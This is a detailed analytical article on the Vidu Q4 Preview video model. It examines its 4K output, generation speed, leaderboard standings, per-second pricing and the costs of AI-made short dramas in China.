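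The other way is to generate a small video and enlarge it. By the earlier count, a 4K clip needs about 250 times as much attention computation as a 540P clip. *UltraGen* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues) reports that this quadratic growth keeps most video diffusion transformers at 720P or below and makes direct generation at 1080P, 2K or 4K impractical. An enlarging network avoids this problem because the small video already fixes the scene, the movement and the acting, so the network mostly needs to look at small areas of the picture.

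LTX-2 refines the enlarged latent in overlapping tiles, which saves a lot of computation. Dividing a picture into four separate tiles keeps the total number of tokens the same but cuts the comparisons between them to a quarter, because each token is compared only with tokens in its own tile. Overlapping the tiles adds back some computation but helps hide the seams.

An enlarger adds plausible detail, which may not be correct. It can give the red coat a convincing weave even if the small video contains only a smooth red area. It also sharpens mistakes from the first stage, so a coil of spaghetti that appears from nowhere in the small video will also appear in the 4K version.

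Advertisers notice such errors more than people watching a short drama on a phone do. 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026), a favourable article about the 4K version of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, uses the example of a watch commercial. The facets of the metal, the pattern on the dial and the date must stay sharp and correct while the camera moves. According to the article, Seedance 2.5 generates 4K directly, so a studio can skip enlargement and the faults it may introduce. The article doesn't give a generation time or compare the result with an enlarged version of the same clip.

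Although the model can generate 4K video directly, 爱范儿 advises users on a tight budget to settle the shot, composition and pace at 480P before generating the final version. This saves money through the user's workflow rather than the model, because most failed attempts then happen at the cheapest resolution.

### Is Q4 Preview's 4K output direct or enlarged?

Shengshu has not explained how Q4 Preview produces its highest-resolution video, and the available evidence is mixed. *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026), an article on the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), describes the 4K output as 直出, "direct output". This could mean that the transformer generates the whole picture at 4K, or only that the service delivers a 4K file without users having to request upscaling separately.

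Until Q4, enlargement was a separate product. Vidu's developer overview from before the launch lists a tool called Smart Super-Resolution, which enlarges videos to 1080p, 2K or 4K. Q4 Preview's two new sizes are also 2K and 4K. Shengshu may have built the tool into the model's service, but it could equally have chosen these sizes because they are standard.

Scenario, a platform that hosts the model, lists all five sizes as ordinary settings on its reference page, *Shengshu Technology* (2026). It describes the larger sizes as sharper and more expensive per second, which would be true of either method.

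Q3's picture sizes are a small clue that it used the compression in the token calculation above. With that compression, one would expect sizes made of whole blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and every size up to 720P in Runware's *vidu q3* fits this pattern. For example, 540P is listed as 960 by 528 pixels rather than 960 by 540, which would not divide into whole blocks. Some of the 1080p sizes, such as 1674 by 1238, don't fit, possibly because Q3 cropped or resized its largest pictures at the end. These sizes don't establish whether Q4 uses the same compression.

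A user could test whether Q4 makes 4K clips by enlarging a smaller video. Scenario lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the starting noise, so the test could use the same seed at 540P and 4K. If Q4 generated both clips directly, their latents would differ in size, and the clips would probably differ in movement and composition. If the 4K clip instead showed the same performance in more detail, down to each blink, Q4 would very likely be enlarging a smaller video. Both clips should use the same prompt and references, with any automatic prompt rewriting switched off. The test should also compare 4K with 720P and 1080p, because the smaller video could be either size.

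### Generation times of Vidu models

Shengshu advertises Q4 Preview's speed but does not appear to have published a generation time. 看点时报, which carried the reseller RunningHub's launch notice, reports that the model further improves speed and cost but gives no figure for either. 钛媒体 describes Q4 Preview as continuing Vidu's record of being both good and fast.

*Vidu(Smart Ultra HD)*, a page from the reseller 302.AI, lists generation times for an older model, Vidu 1.5, with its enlargement feature. A 4-second clip took 90 seconds at 720P and 320 seconds at 1080P, while an 8-second clip at 720P took 250 seconds. Doubling the length made generation take 2.8 times as long, and 2.25 times as many pixels made it take 3.6 times as long. These are rounded figures from a reseller, but the times rise faster than the size of the video, as the attention calculation predicts.

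Shengshu then advertised about 10 seconds per clip for Vidu 2.0. The later Q1 was slower in practice, with recent requests in its reference-to-video mode averaging about 143 seconds, according to WaveSpeedAI, another platform that hosts video models. Those clips are 5 seconds long at 1080p, so each second of video took nearly half a minute to generate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Shengshu's is an advertised time, probably for a small clip, and WaveSpeedAI's comes from its own system.

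Since Vidu Q2, Shengshu has sold faster versions alongside its main models. Vidu's overview lists a Q2 Turbo and a Q2 Pro Fast, and describes the Pro Fast as fast, cheap and stable. Q3 also has a Turbo version, which Scenario describes as faster than Q3 Pro. Scenario's page lists no Turbo version of Q4. Distillation is a common way to make faster versions, but Shengshu has not said how it made its own. Kuaishou also sells a lighter version of its latest model, called Kling 4.0 Flash, and markets it on speed and low price, according to 钛媒体.

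Shengshu's live model S1 is very fast, but it generates video continuously instead of working on a whole clip at once, so its speed is a poor guide to Q4's. TurboDiffusion leaves models that generate a video piece by piece, in order, for future work.

TurboDiffusion generates 5 seconds of 720P video with Wan in 24 seconds on a single RTX 5090, before decoding. At the same frame rate, a 16-second clip would take roughly 3.2 to 10 times as long, or about 77 seconds to four minutes, depending on how much of the time attention takes up. Q4 may have a larger or smaller network, and it also generates sound, so its actual time could lie well outside this range.

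A useful measurement of Q4's generation time would state the clip's length, resolution and frame rate. Artificial Analysis' *Vidu Q2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* uses a 5-second clip at 1080p and 24 frames per second, or the closest settings a model offers. The site also tracks how times vary between requests and from day to day, since a service that usually takes one minute may take five when demand is high.

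Even a reliable waiting time would not show how efficient the model is, because a company can split one clip across eight chips and deliver it several times sooner without reducing the total computation. Distillation and sparse attention do reduce it, so they can lower Shengshu's costs as well as the user's wait.

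## Where Vidu stands in blind comparisons

The hands-on tests rest on the judgement of a few journalists who knew which model they were testing. Two public ranking sites, Artificial Analysis and Arena, collect thousands of votes from people who aren't told which model made each clip. By early December 2026, neither site appears to have published a score for Q4 Preview, so the best figures available are for its predecessor, Q3.

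### From votes to an Elo score

In a blind comparison, two models receive the same input, such as a picture of Anna at the café door and a prompt describing what she does next. A voter watches both clips without seeing the models' names and picks the better one. The site repeats this with many inputs, pairs of models and voters, then converts the votes into an Elo score for each model, named after a rating system for chess players.

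The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model's clip:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

P is the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B, and d is A's score minus B's. P is 50% when d is 0, 64% when d is 100 and 91% when d is 400.

Artificial Analysis calculates the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as described in its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Each video model has a strength s, and model A beats model B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). The Elo score is this strength on a logarithmic scale, 400 · log₁₀(s) + k, where k is a constant.

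Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 votes out of 100, and B to C in another 60 out of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. The odds of A beating C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance, even if no voter has seen A and C together. Real votes are never this consistent, so the software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

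Giving each model a single score also assumes that the models have one consistent order. If C usually beats A in scenes with dialogue but loses in all others, the scores average out that difference.

Subtracting one score from another cancels the constant k, so the votes determine only the gaps between scores. The site has to choose the level of the scale, usually by giving one model, the anchor, a fixed score of 1000.

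### Q3 on the October 2026 board

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks models on image-to-video with sound, one of Q4 Preview's two modes. On 26 October 2026 it had 23 entries. The last column of the table below gives the formula's result for each model's gap with Q3 Pro.

| Place | Model | Elo score | Predicted votes against Q3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1140 | 67% |
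| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | 67% |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | 67% |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | 66% |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1127 | 65% |
| 13 | Veo 3.1 | 1028 | 52% |
| 16 | Vidu Q3 Pro | 1016 | – |
| 18 | Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1000 | 48% |
| 20 | Vidu Q3 Turbo | 967 | 43% |

Q3 Pro was 124 points behind the leader, MiniMax H3. With d = 124, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.31)), or about 67%, so voters would prefer MiniMax H3's clip about two times out of three. Q3 Pro was clearly behind, but by much less than its 16th place suggests.

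The rankings are also uncertain. Q3 Pro's score came from 4,953 comparisons and had a 95% interval of 1001 to 1031. Given the uncertainty in all the scores, Artificial Analysis put the model's true rank between 13th and 17th, and could not reliably rank the top seven models against one another either. Q3 Pro was effectively level with Veo 3.1 Fast, with one point between them, and slightly ahead of Kling 3.0.

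Q3 Turbo, which Shengshu sells on speed, trailed Q3 Pro by 49 points. The loss of quality is modest, since voters would choose the Pro clip about 57% of the time.

Entries could score well at lower resolutions. The top two made video at 768p and 720p, while the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 came 18th.

Q4 Preview was not on the leaderboard, where the only entry with an October 2026 release date was FLUX 3 Max. To match the leaders, Q4 would have to beat Q3 Pro in about two thirds of comparisons. A studio could test this roughly by showing colleagues 100 unlabelled pairs of clips, each with one clip from Q4 and one from Q3 Pro. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a 67% preference from a tie but too large to place Q4 among the leaders.

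### Shengshu's claim to second place in the world

The October result looks very different from the company's own account at the start of the year. TechIntelPro's *Vidu Q3 & Q2 Pro Upgrades* (2 February 2026) relayed the company's claim that Artificial Analysis ranked Q3 first in China and second in the world, without specifying which of the site's leaderboards.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from June 2026 helps check the claim against later results. It ranked Q3 Pro 10th of 23, with 1079 points, while Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied for first with 1211. But six of the nine entries above Q3 Pro came out in February or later. Among models released by the end of January, only Veo 3.1 (1094), Veo 3.1 Fast (1089) and OpenAI's Sora 2 (1080) scored higher, and the best Chinese rival, Wan 2.6, had 1029.

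First place in China is therefore plausible for the date of the claim, but second place in the world is harder to confirm. Q3 Pro was one point behind Sora 2, and each score had a margin of error of 9 points, so the two were effectively tied for the place behind Google's models. These scores are also from June, and the order in January may have been slightly different.

Arena's image-to-video leaderboard supports the half of the claim about Chinese models more directly. On 10 February, Arena (2026) ranked a Shengshu model 7th of 33 with 1351 points, the highest of any Chinese entry. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a copy of the table, identifies the model as Vidu Q3 Pro. The six models ahead of it came from Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Alibaba's best model was 12 points behind, with overlapping margins of error, so Shengshu's lead among Chinese models was narrow. Arena's text-to-video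 leaderboard listed 37 models in early March, none of them from Shengshu.

Q3 Pro then lost ground quickly:

| Board | Date in 2026 | Q3 Pro's place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, image-to-video | 10 February | 7th of 33 | 1351 |
| Arena, image-to-video | 6 March | 7th of 37 | 1353 |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | June | 10th of 23 | 1079 |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 24 August | 18th of 31 | 1060 |
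| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 26 October | 16th of 23 | 1016 |
| Arena, image-to-video | 1 December | 21st of 51 | Below 1410 |

Most of the fall on Arena probably came from new competitors. xAI's Grok Imagine Video at 720p led the February board with 1402 points. On the 1 December board it had 1410 points but ranked 15th. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led that board with 1510, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1498, and MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 with 1495 each. A company's claim to second place can be fair when it is made and badly out of date a few months later.

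Q4 Preview is not among the top 15 on the December board and does not appear to be listed lower down. IT之家 notes that a new model must collect a certain number of votes before Arena lists it. That may not fully explain the absence, because Kling 4.0 became generally available a week after Q4 Preview and is already second. Shengshu may not have made Q4 available to Arena. Either way, the missing score is not evidence that Q4 is worse than its rivals.

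The earlier Vidu models suggest how much a new generation can gain. On 6 March, Arena rated Shengshu's best model at 1353 and its next best at 1244, a gap of 109 points. If Q4 improved on Q3 by the same amount, it would score about 1462, roughly tenth place in December. That large improvement would still leave it about 50 points behind the leader.

### Why scores from different boards don't match

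Q3 Pro gained 28 points relative to Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) between August and October on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, moving from 12 points below it to 16 points above. Q3 Pro's listed score fell from 1060 to 1016 over the same period, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the site changed which model is fixed at 1000, from Seedance 1.5 pro to that Kling model.

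The difference between Arena and Artificial Analysis is larger still. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives both sites' image-to-video scores from spring 2026. Seedance 2.0 scored 1454 on Arena and 1182 on Artificial Analysis's ranking for video with sound. HappyHorse-1.0 scored 1444 and 1168. Both models scored more than 270 points higher on Arena, but the gap between them was nearly the same on both sites, at 10 and 14 points.

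Artificial Analysis's scores for Vidu Q2 (1174, on that model's page) and Q3 Pro (1016, from October) come from different sets of votes, so the gap does not show that voters prefer the older Q2. Arena's December board, which compares the generations on one scale, has Q3 Pro in 21st place, Q2 Turbo in 35th and Q2 Pro in 42nd.

Shifting every score on a board by the same amount leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, but those gaps depend on the prompts, the competing models and the voters. Two boards therefore can't be merged just by subtracting the difference between their anchors.

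### Who votes and what they see

Arena ranks models by anonymous votes from its users. Artificial Analysis also counted votes from the public in June and August, but by October its boards with sound used only evaluators it had recruited and screened. Q3 Pro's image-to-video score was based on 15,075 votes in August and on 4,953 votes from the screened evaluators in October.

By early December, Artificial Analysis was using version 2.1 of its image-to-video leaderboard, where voters can switch between the two clips in one player and must let each run for at least 8 seconds. The site asks them to judge the sound through headphones and sets all clips to a similar loudness so that a model can't win by being louder. It also gives short hints about the qualities the prompt is meant to test and keeps the starting image visible beside the clips.

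About one in five text-to-video comparisons is a check with an answer most people agree on. If a voter does poorly on these checks, the site rejects their whole session. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove some with unusual taste. The score therefore reflects what a typical attentive viewer prefers, which is more useful for a mass-market serial than for a film with a deliberately strange style.

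The site generates the clips at standard settings, including a 10-second length and a 16:9 aspect ratio. It uses the developer's default number of steps and guidance strength, and rewrites prompts automatically only if the developer recommends it. This makes the comparison fair for someone who uses a model as delivered, but it does not measure what an experienced user could get from the model by adjusting the prompt or settings.

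Some of Q4 Preview's selling points would therefore not count in the comparison. The site reduces anything larger than 1080p to that size before showing it, which removes the advantage of 2K and 4K. It would also not test whether Q4 can sustain a performance for the full 16 seconds. The wide picture also doesn't suit short dramas, which are made for phones and usually fill an upright screen.

Artificial Analysis sorts its prompts by ten uses, including advertising, architecture and app design, and by ten abilities, such as physics, camera control and lip sync. It spreads comparisons evenly across the combinations, so only about a tenth of them cover live-action film, the category that includes short-drama episodes. The site publishes separate rankings for individual uses and abilities once they have enough votes. A drama producer would learn more about Q4 from rankings for live-action film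 and dialogue than from the overall score.

### What a vote between two clips can't measure

One category on the Artificial Analysis board tests whether a character stays the same across several shots, but all the shots are within one 10-second clip. A model could pass every such test and still change the shape of a character's nose slightly from one clip to the next.

Both sites rank text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing, but neither ranks reference-to-video. Their image-to-video comparisons use only one picture each, so they don't test Q4 with the fifteen reference images and three voice recordings it can accept.

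This omission matters more as the feature spreads. DoNews describes support for fifteen pictures as the new common standard. In the fruit-stall test, Q4 Preview got only the sunshade wrong, while Seedance 2.5, one of the leaders on the October board, lost a moped and turned a horseshoe magnet into a round one. A voter who had not seen the reference pictures would not have known that the magnet was the wrong shape.

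Blind votes also record only which clip is better, not whether either is good enough. All four models in the DoNews test failed to wind spaghetti round a fork, yet a blind vote between any two of them would still have produced a winner. A benchmark with fixed scores can give a failure zero points. SuperCLUE, a Chinese test that placed Q3 Pro joint fourth among Chinese image-to-video models in October, does this when restrictions prevent a model from producing a clip, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026).

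For a producer, the biggest gap in blind comparisons is that they don't measure the usable share, the fraction of generated seconds that ends up in the finished work. Suppose model A makes a superb clip half the time and a ruined one the other half, while model B always makes a decent, usable clip. Voters choose A when its clip is superb and B when A's is ruined, so each model gets half the votes and they have the same Elo score. But a producer using A has to generate about twice as many clips to finish an episode.

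## What a short drama costs to make with the model

The usable share matters most to studios that generate video in bulk. In China, many of these studios make short dramas. IT之家 lists short dramas first among the uses for Q4 Preview, ahead of advertising, social media and film. The Vidu series' slogan, 为剧而生, means roughly "born for drama".

### Half a million dramas in ten months

*China's AI short-drama boom* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the number of micro and short dramas released in China between January and October 2026 at about 550,000, 17 times the total for all of 2025. The 550,000 figure comes from Cao Shumin, who heads the national broadcasting regulator. More than 94% of the dramas were AI-made, or about 1,700 new AI titles a day.

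The analytics firm DataEye estimates that the Chinese market for AI short dramas exceeded 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, and forecasts 40 billion for the year. These figures imply a sharp slowdown, from about 4.4 billion yuan a month to about 2.6 billion over the remaining seven months, which Xinhua does not explain. Model developers receive only a small part of this money. The research firm 头豹 (LeadLeo), which 网易 cites, puts the Chinese market for video generation models at about 3.7 billion yuan in 2026, and that total also includes sales to advertisers and other customers.

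The audience is at least 600 million viewers, but most titles lose money. DataEye puts the break-even point at 50 million views, and only 1.3% of AI short dramas reach it. A person working alone on a small budget needs far fewer views to break even than a studio with salaries to pay, so the true share of profitable titles may be higher.

The low success rate explains a large part of the interest in cheap generation. If 1.3% of titles succeed, a producer needs about 77 attempts per hit on average, and halving the cost of each title lets the same budget cover twice as many attempts. An industry employee told 钛媒体 that their company ranks its scripts and uses stronger models only for the best ones, but that even this costs more than it can afford.

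Shengshu was also the chief technical supporter of the film *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, according to 网易's *中国AI视频TOP3开卷！1秒不到1毛钱，3D漫质感拉满* (2026), a favourable article from the week after Q4 Preview's launch. The film's promoters billed it as China's first AI feature for cinemas. It opened on 23 October and had earned only 1.8 million yuan by 11 November. Its producer, Bona Film Group, calls it an experiment and is already making another.

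### From script to finished episode

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) reports on a visit to Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, and describes each stage of the work. Qidian uses its own platform, Yudian, and the article does not mention Vidu, but a studio using Q4 Preview would go through much the same steps.

**Script.** An employee types the word "script", and within seconds Yudian produces an outline based on popular dramas and online trends. A team leader checks the outline before the system writes dialogue and a storyboard (pictures of the planned shots). A separate model then grades the project on more than ten criteria, such as the strength of the cliffhanger, the emotional pacing and the risk of trouble with content reviewers.

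Qidian keeps a digital store of characters, places, objects and lighting setups to reuse in later scenes and productions. For one romance, artists tried several costumes on the female lead and asked for more skin texture and natural imperfections to make her look less artificial. With Q4 Preview, a studio could attach the approved pictures of her to every clip she appears in.

These pictures cost little. Vidu's list price for developers is $0.04 for a 1080p image based on one to three references. Two hundred attempts would cost $8, or about 54 yuan at 6.75 yuan to the dollar, and the chosen images could be reused across a hundred episodes.

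One Qidian prompt covers seconds 45 to 60 of an episode, in which a man in a watch repair shop lunges for a pocket watch and a woman shatters its central gear. The prompt specifies the camera, lenses and lighting, and sets the first shot at three seconds. The passage would fit into one 16-second clip from Q4 Preview, so there would be no separate clips to match and join.

A long clip also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a 16-second clip has four parts, and each turns out well 70% of the time, independently of the others. All four succeed in 24% of clips (0.7⁴). Little is lost if the editor can cut the bad parts and keep the rest, but a continuous camera movement through all four parts has to succeed as a whole.

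The team generates a shot, watches it and changes the prompt until the movement and composition work. Qidian's staff can also place characters and objects in a 3D space to show the model where they belong. On demanding projects, they may spend hours or days refining what the model first produced almost instantly.

Chinese studios call this repeated generation 抽卡, "drawing cards", after the random rewards in mobile games. Some companies have employed people specifically to do it. According to 钛媒体, these workers divide a script into 15-second pieces, generate each piece repeatedly, pick the best result and adjust the prompts.

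**Editing.** An editor still has to assemble the clips, cut around mistakes, balance the voices and add music and subtitles. Q4's reference recordings can reduce the work on voices by keeping a voice consistent between clips, so the editor doesn't have to replace it.

People also make most of the creative decisions in the better-known productions. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes the three-person team behind *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series about monsters. The team used AI for images, basic voices and rendering, but handled the script, characters, cinematography and post-production themselves. They spent nearly two months preparing, which included designing the characters and a consistent visual style. By contrast, Xinhua reports that a team can finish a 100-episode AI series in three days.

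### What Q4 Preview costs per second

Shengshu does not appear to have published a full price table for Q4 Preview, and its developer price list from May 2026 ends with Q3. The most specific figures come from 钛媒体, which reports that image-to-video costs about 0.60 yuan per second at 720P and 0.75 yuan at 1080P through the API, which lets other software use the model.

These prices are seven to eight times the advertised starting price of 0.09 yuan, which probably applies to 540P, the lowest resolution, though the launch reports don't say so. The price also depends on how the customer buys. On the Vidu website, a two-month discount lowers the price of some settings to a few hundredths of a yuan per second. If the discount began with the launch on 8 October, it would end around 8 December.

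The table compares prices per second of video in yuan, with dollar prices converted at 6.75.

| Model | 540P | 720P | 1080P | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q4 Preview, API | Not reported | 0.60 | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.01 | Not offered |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.47 | Not offered |
| Kling, before version 4.0 | Not reported | 0.90 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Not reported | About 1.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
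| Seedance 2.5 | Not reported | About 1.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

The Q3 prices are for image-to-video and come from Vidu's list. Cloudflare's *Vidu Q3 Pro* gives the same dollar prices for that model. Kling's figures come from 钛媒体, which wrote before Kuaishou announced its API prices for Kling 4.0.

The Seedance figures are estimates, because ByteDance charges by the token. 钛媒体 gives 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 at 720P without references, and 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5. For earlier Seedance models, ByteDance counted one token for every 1,024 pixels of each frame. If the same rule applies, one second of 720P video at 24 frames per second uses 21,600 tokens, and Seedance 2.5 costs about 1.5 yuan per second.

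At equal resolution, Q4 Preview is therefore a third cheaper than the older Kling at 720P and well under half the price of Seedance 2.5. However, Shengshu's Q3 Turbo costs about a third less than Q4 at both resolutions. Vidu also offered very low prices before Q4. Q3 Turbo's reference-to-video mode costs $0.015 (about 0.10 yuan) per second at 540P in off-peak hours, almost the same as Q4's advertised minimum.

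Resellers' promotional prices are even lower, such as RunningHub's 0.03 yuan at 540P. The platform SkyProduction offered Q4 Preview free from 30 November to 2 December, according to 财菁在线's *Vidu Q4 Preview限时免费！SkyProduction × Vidu联合活动开启！* (2026). Users first had to pay for a plan or credits, then publish a video made with the model in a post naming both brands. Free clips were limited to 720p, and normal prices applied afterwards, so a studio can't base the budget for a long series on the offer.

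### Five times as much video for the same money

钛媒体 reports this claim more cautiously than the launch text did, calling it the company's own estimate and giving the figure as *up to* about five times. It doesn't name the comparison model either.

The API prices do not support a factor of five. 钛媒体 gives 0.63 yuan per second for Q3 Pro, apparently a Chinese price, since it is lower than the converted dollar price. By that figure, Q4 at 720P provides only 5% more video per yuan than Q3 Pro. By the dollar price list, it provides about 1.4 times as much. Q4 provides 1.5 times as much video per yuan as the older Kling at 720P, 1.6 times as much as Kling at 1080P, and about 2.5 times as much as Seedance 2.5.

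At 540P, the same budget buys 3.75 times as much video at Q4's starting price as at Q3 Pro's list price. This comparison favours Q4 because it sets a temporary minimum price against a regular one. For the same budget to buy five times as much video as at Q3 Pro's Chinese price, Q4 would have to cost about 0.13 yuan per second at the same resolution. The website discount may bring the price that low for some settings, but a studio that uses the API would not benefit.

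### The price of a 90-second episode

A producer pays for the discarded seconds as well as those in the finished episode:

cost = price per second × finished seconds ÷ usable share

At 0.09 yuan per second, a 90-second episode would cost 8.10 yuan if every generated second were good enough to keep. If the producer keeps one second in five, the cost is 0.09 × 90 ÷ 0.2 = 40.50 yuan. At one in twenty, it is 162 yuan.

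| Price per generated second | All kept | One in five kept | One in twenty kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 yuan, RunningHub at 540P | 2.70 | 13.50 | 54 |
| 0.09 yuan, Shengshu's lowest price | 8.10 | 40.50 | 162 |
| 0.60 yuan, API at 720P | 54 | 270 | 1,080 |
| 0.75 yuan, API at 1080P | 67.50 | 337.50 | 1,350 |

The usable share is lower than the fraction of clips that succeed, because editors rarely use a whole clip. If a team keeps one clip in three and uses 10 seconds of each 16-second clip it keeps, the share is 1/3 × 10/16, or about 21%. A two-second shot wastes at least one second because Q4's shortest clip is three seconds, unless the prompt combines it with other shots.

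No source gives the share of Q4 Preview's clips that are usable. For comparison, the brokerage 中银证券, cited by 钛媒体, estimated that Seedance 2.0 succeeds on the first attempt up to about 90% of the time, against an earlier industry average of about 20%. The article doesn't define success, and the 90% figure can't apply to every scene, since even the newer Seedance 2.5 failed the spaghetti test.

If both percentages were usable shares, raising the share from 20% to 90% would cut the cost of a 1080P episode on Q4 from 337.50 yuan to 75. That saving is much larger than any gap between Q4 and its rivals in the price table. A model with a lower list price can therefore cost more per usable second. At 1080P, Q4's price is 62.5% of the older Kling's, so Q4 costs less per usable second only if its usable share is more than 62.5% of Kling's. For example, if 80 of every 100 seconds from Kling were usable,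 Q4 would need more than 50.

According to the launch text in 中金在线, the price of one video is a poor measure of affordability unless you also know how many attempts a usable shot takes, and a model that produces many unusable results can raise the cost of rework.

### Cheap trials and expensive final versions

Shengshu intends creators to test several openings, scripts and shots at low cost, then produce the final version in 2K or 4K, according to IT之家. Luo, the chief executive, told 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) that greater efficiency should give creators the freedom to try another shot or make another version.

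The method works best if the final version shows the same performance as the chosen trial. If Q4 generates 4K directly rather than enlarging a smaller clip, the performance will probably change, and the pause or smile that made the team choose the trial may come out differently.

A careful budget therefore treats the final version as a new round of attempts:

cost = finished seconds × (trial price ÷ trial share + final price ÷ final share)

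For example, a team generates trials at 0.09 yuan per second and keeps one second in five. It then generates the final version at 1080P for 0.75 yuan per second. Half of the final seconds are usable because the trials improved the prompt and references. The 90-second episode costs 90 × (0.09 ÷ 0.2 + 0.75 ÷ 0.5) = 175.50 yuan, about half the 337.50 yuan it would cost to generate everything at 1080P and keep one second in five.

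At these prices, the trials save money once they raise the usable share of the final clips from 20% to about 23%. If they do not raise it at all, the team spends an extra 40.50 yuan.

The starting price is an even poorer guide to the cost of 4K. 网易 reports only that ultra-high definition costs tenths of a yuan per second. If one second in five is kept, an episode made entirely in 4K would cost 405 yuan at 0.90 yuan per second, the top of that range. That is ten times the cost at 0.09 yuan per second. At the older Kling's price of 3 yuan per second, the episode would cost 1,350 yuan.

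Enlarging the selected trials is a cheaper way to deliver 4K, and it preserves the performance the team chose, along with any mistakes in it. Vidu's list price for enlarging a video to 4K is $0.20 per second, or about 121.50 yuan for 90 seconds. The trials add 40.50 yuan, bringing the total to 162 yuan, so even free trials would reduce it by only a quarter.

A team that wants real 4K detail could also take a still from the chosen trial, enlarge and correct it, and use it as the first frame of a new 4K clip. That clip would start with the still's composition and costumes, but the acting could differ. Many short-drama producers can skip 4K because 1080P is sharp enough for a phone.

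### What reported productions spend

Actual budgets are far higher than the 40.50 yuan per episode in the earlier example. Xinhua reports that *Guixu*, a science fiction series from May 2026, cost about 2,000 yuan in computing per finished minute. At that rate, a 90-second episode would cost about 3,000 yuan, roughly 74 times as much as in the example.

The series has 12 episodes of about eight minutes, or 96 minutes in all, so computing came to roughly 192,000 yuan out of a total investment of about 200,000. The creator worked alone and had no formal film training. The budget leaves almost nothing for wages, so it probably excludes most of the creator's time. *Guixu* later reached 100 million views.

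Computing for *Guixu* cost about 33 yuan per finished second, which would buy 44 seconds of video at Q4's 1080P price. The series predates Q4, and the money may also have paid for a more expensive model, images, sound or upscaling, so its creator did not necessarily discard 43 of every 44 seconds generated. Still, the figure shows that an ambitious series can spend far more on computing than a simple estimate suggests.

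A typical episode of *The Inverse Zone* cost 4,000 to 5,000 yuan, and episodes with large scenes, complex effects or difficult lighting cost more than 10,000 yuan. The team used Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. Li and Li do not give the length of an episode or separate computing from other costs, so the amounts can't be converted into a price per second.

When generation prices are low, wages matter more to the total cost. If an editor earning 50 yuan an hour spends eight hours on a 90-second episode, the wages come to 400 yuan, about ten times the cost of generating the episode at 0.09 yuan a second with one second in five kept. Lowering the price to RunningHub's 0.03 yuan a second would save 27 yuan, about 6% of the total, while finishing an hour and a half earlier would save 75 yuan. A higher usable share saves both money and working time, because someone has to watch the failed clips.

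A lower price per second has a much larger effect for a creator like *Guixu*'s, who pays mostly for computing, and for high-volume producers who spend little time on each episode. Six people made 1,000 episodes of *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a series about modern soldiers in medieval China, in less than three months. Each episode is under two minutes long, and the series has more than 4 billion views.

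AI production is still much cheaper than filming. According to Xinhua, premium AI short dramas in the first quarter of 2026 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent live-action ones. It suggests that a live-action production comparable to *Guixu* could cost up to 100 times as much. The larger factor is plausible only for stories like *Guixu*, with disasters or alien worlds that a film crew would have to build, because simple scenes such as two people talking in a café are cheap to film.

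### Actors and crews

Much of the saving comes from not hiring people. Luo Xinyuan, 21, spent more than a year acting in short dramas in Hengdian, a centre of Chinese film production. Since May 2026 she has worked at a tourist site, playing a character from a martial arts novel. She told Li and Li that AI dramas would make things even harder unless short dramas offered richer stories. Other actors have also found less work and changed jobs.

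The reports give no total for jobs lost, and one actor's experience is not enough to estimate it. Zhang Peng, a culture researcher at Nanjing Normal University, expects structural disruption rather than the immediate replacement of all actors. The release figures fit either view. The number of titles rose seventeenfold, and producers would never have filmed that many, so most AI dramas did not replace a filmed one. But they compete with filmed dramas for the same viewers and revenue.

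Crew members have more ways to stay in the industry, because AI studios need their knowledge. Qidian has hired lighting artists, animators and cinematographers to turn what they know into prompts and presets. One of them, Ma Shuan, worked in film for nearly two decades, including on the effects for *The Wandering Earth*. Chen Hao, who builds the Yudian platform, spent almost ten years learning visual effects software. "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it," he told Sixth Tone. He said one click could sometimes beat two or three days of his work.

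The new tools have also allowed people from outside the industry to make short dramas. The *Armed into the Song Dynasty* team includes a former ride-hailing driver, a delivery worker and an office employee. Its lead planner, Zhang Hansheng, is 54 and taught himself AI video generation. Demand for AI-assisted video editors in China was 179% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to a report by the broadcaster CCTV cited by the *Global Times*. Comparing that increase with the work that actors and crews have lost would require the actual number of jobs.

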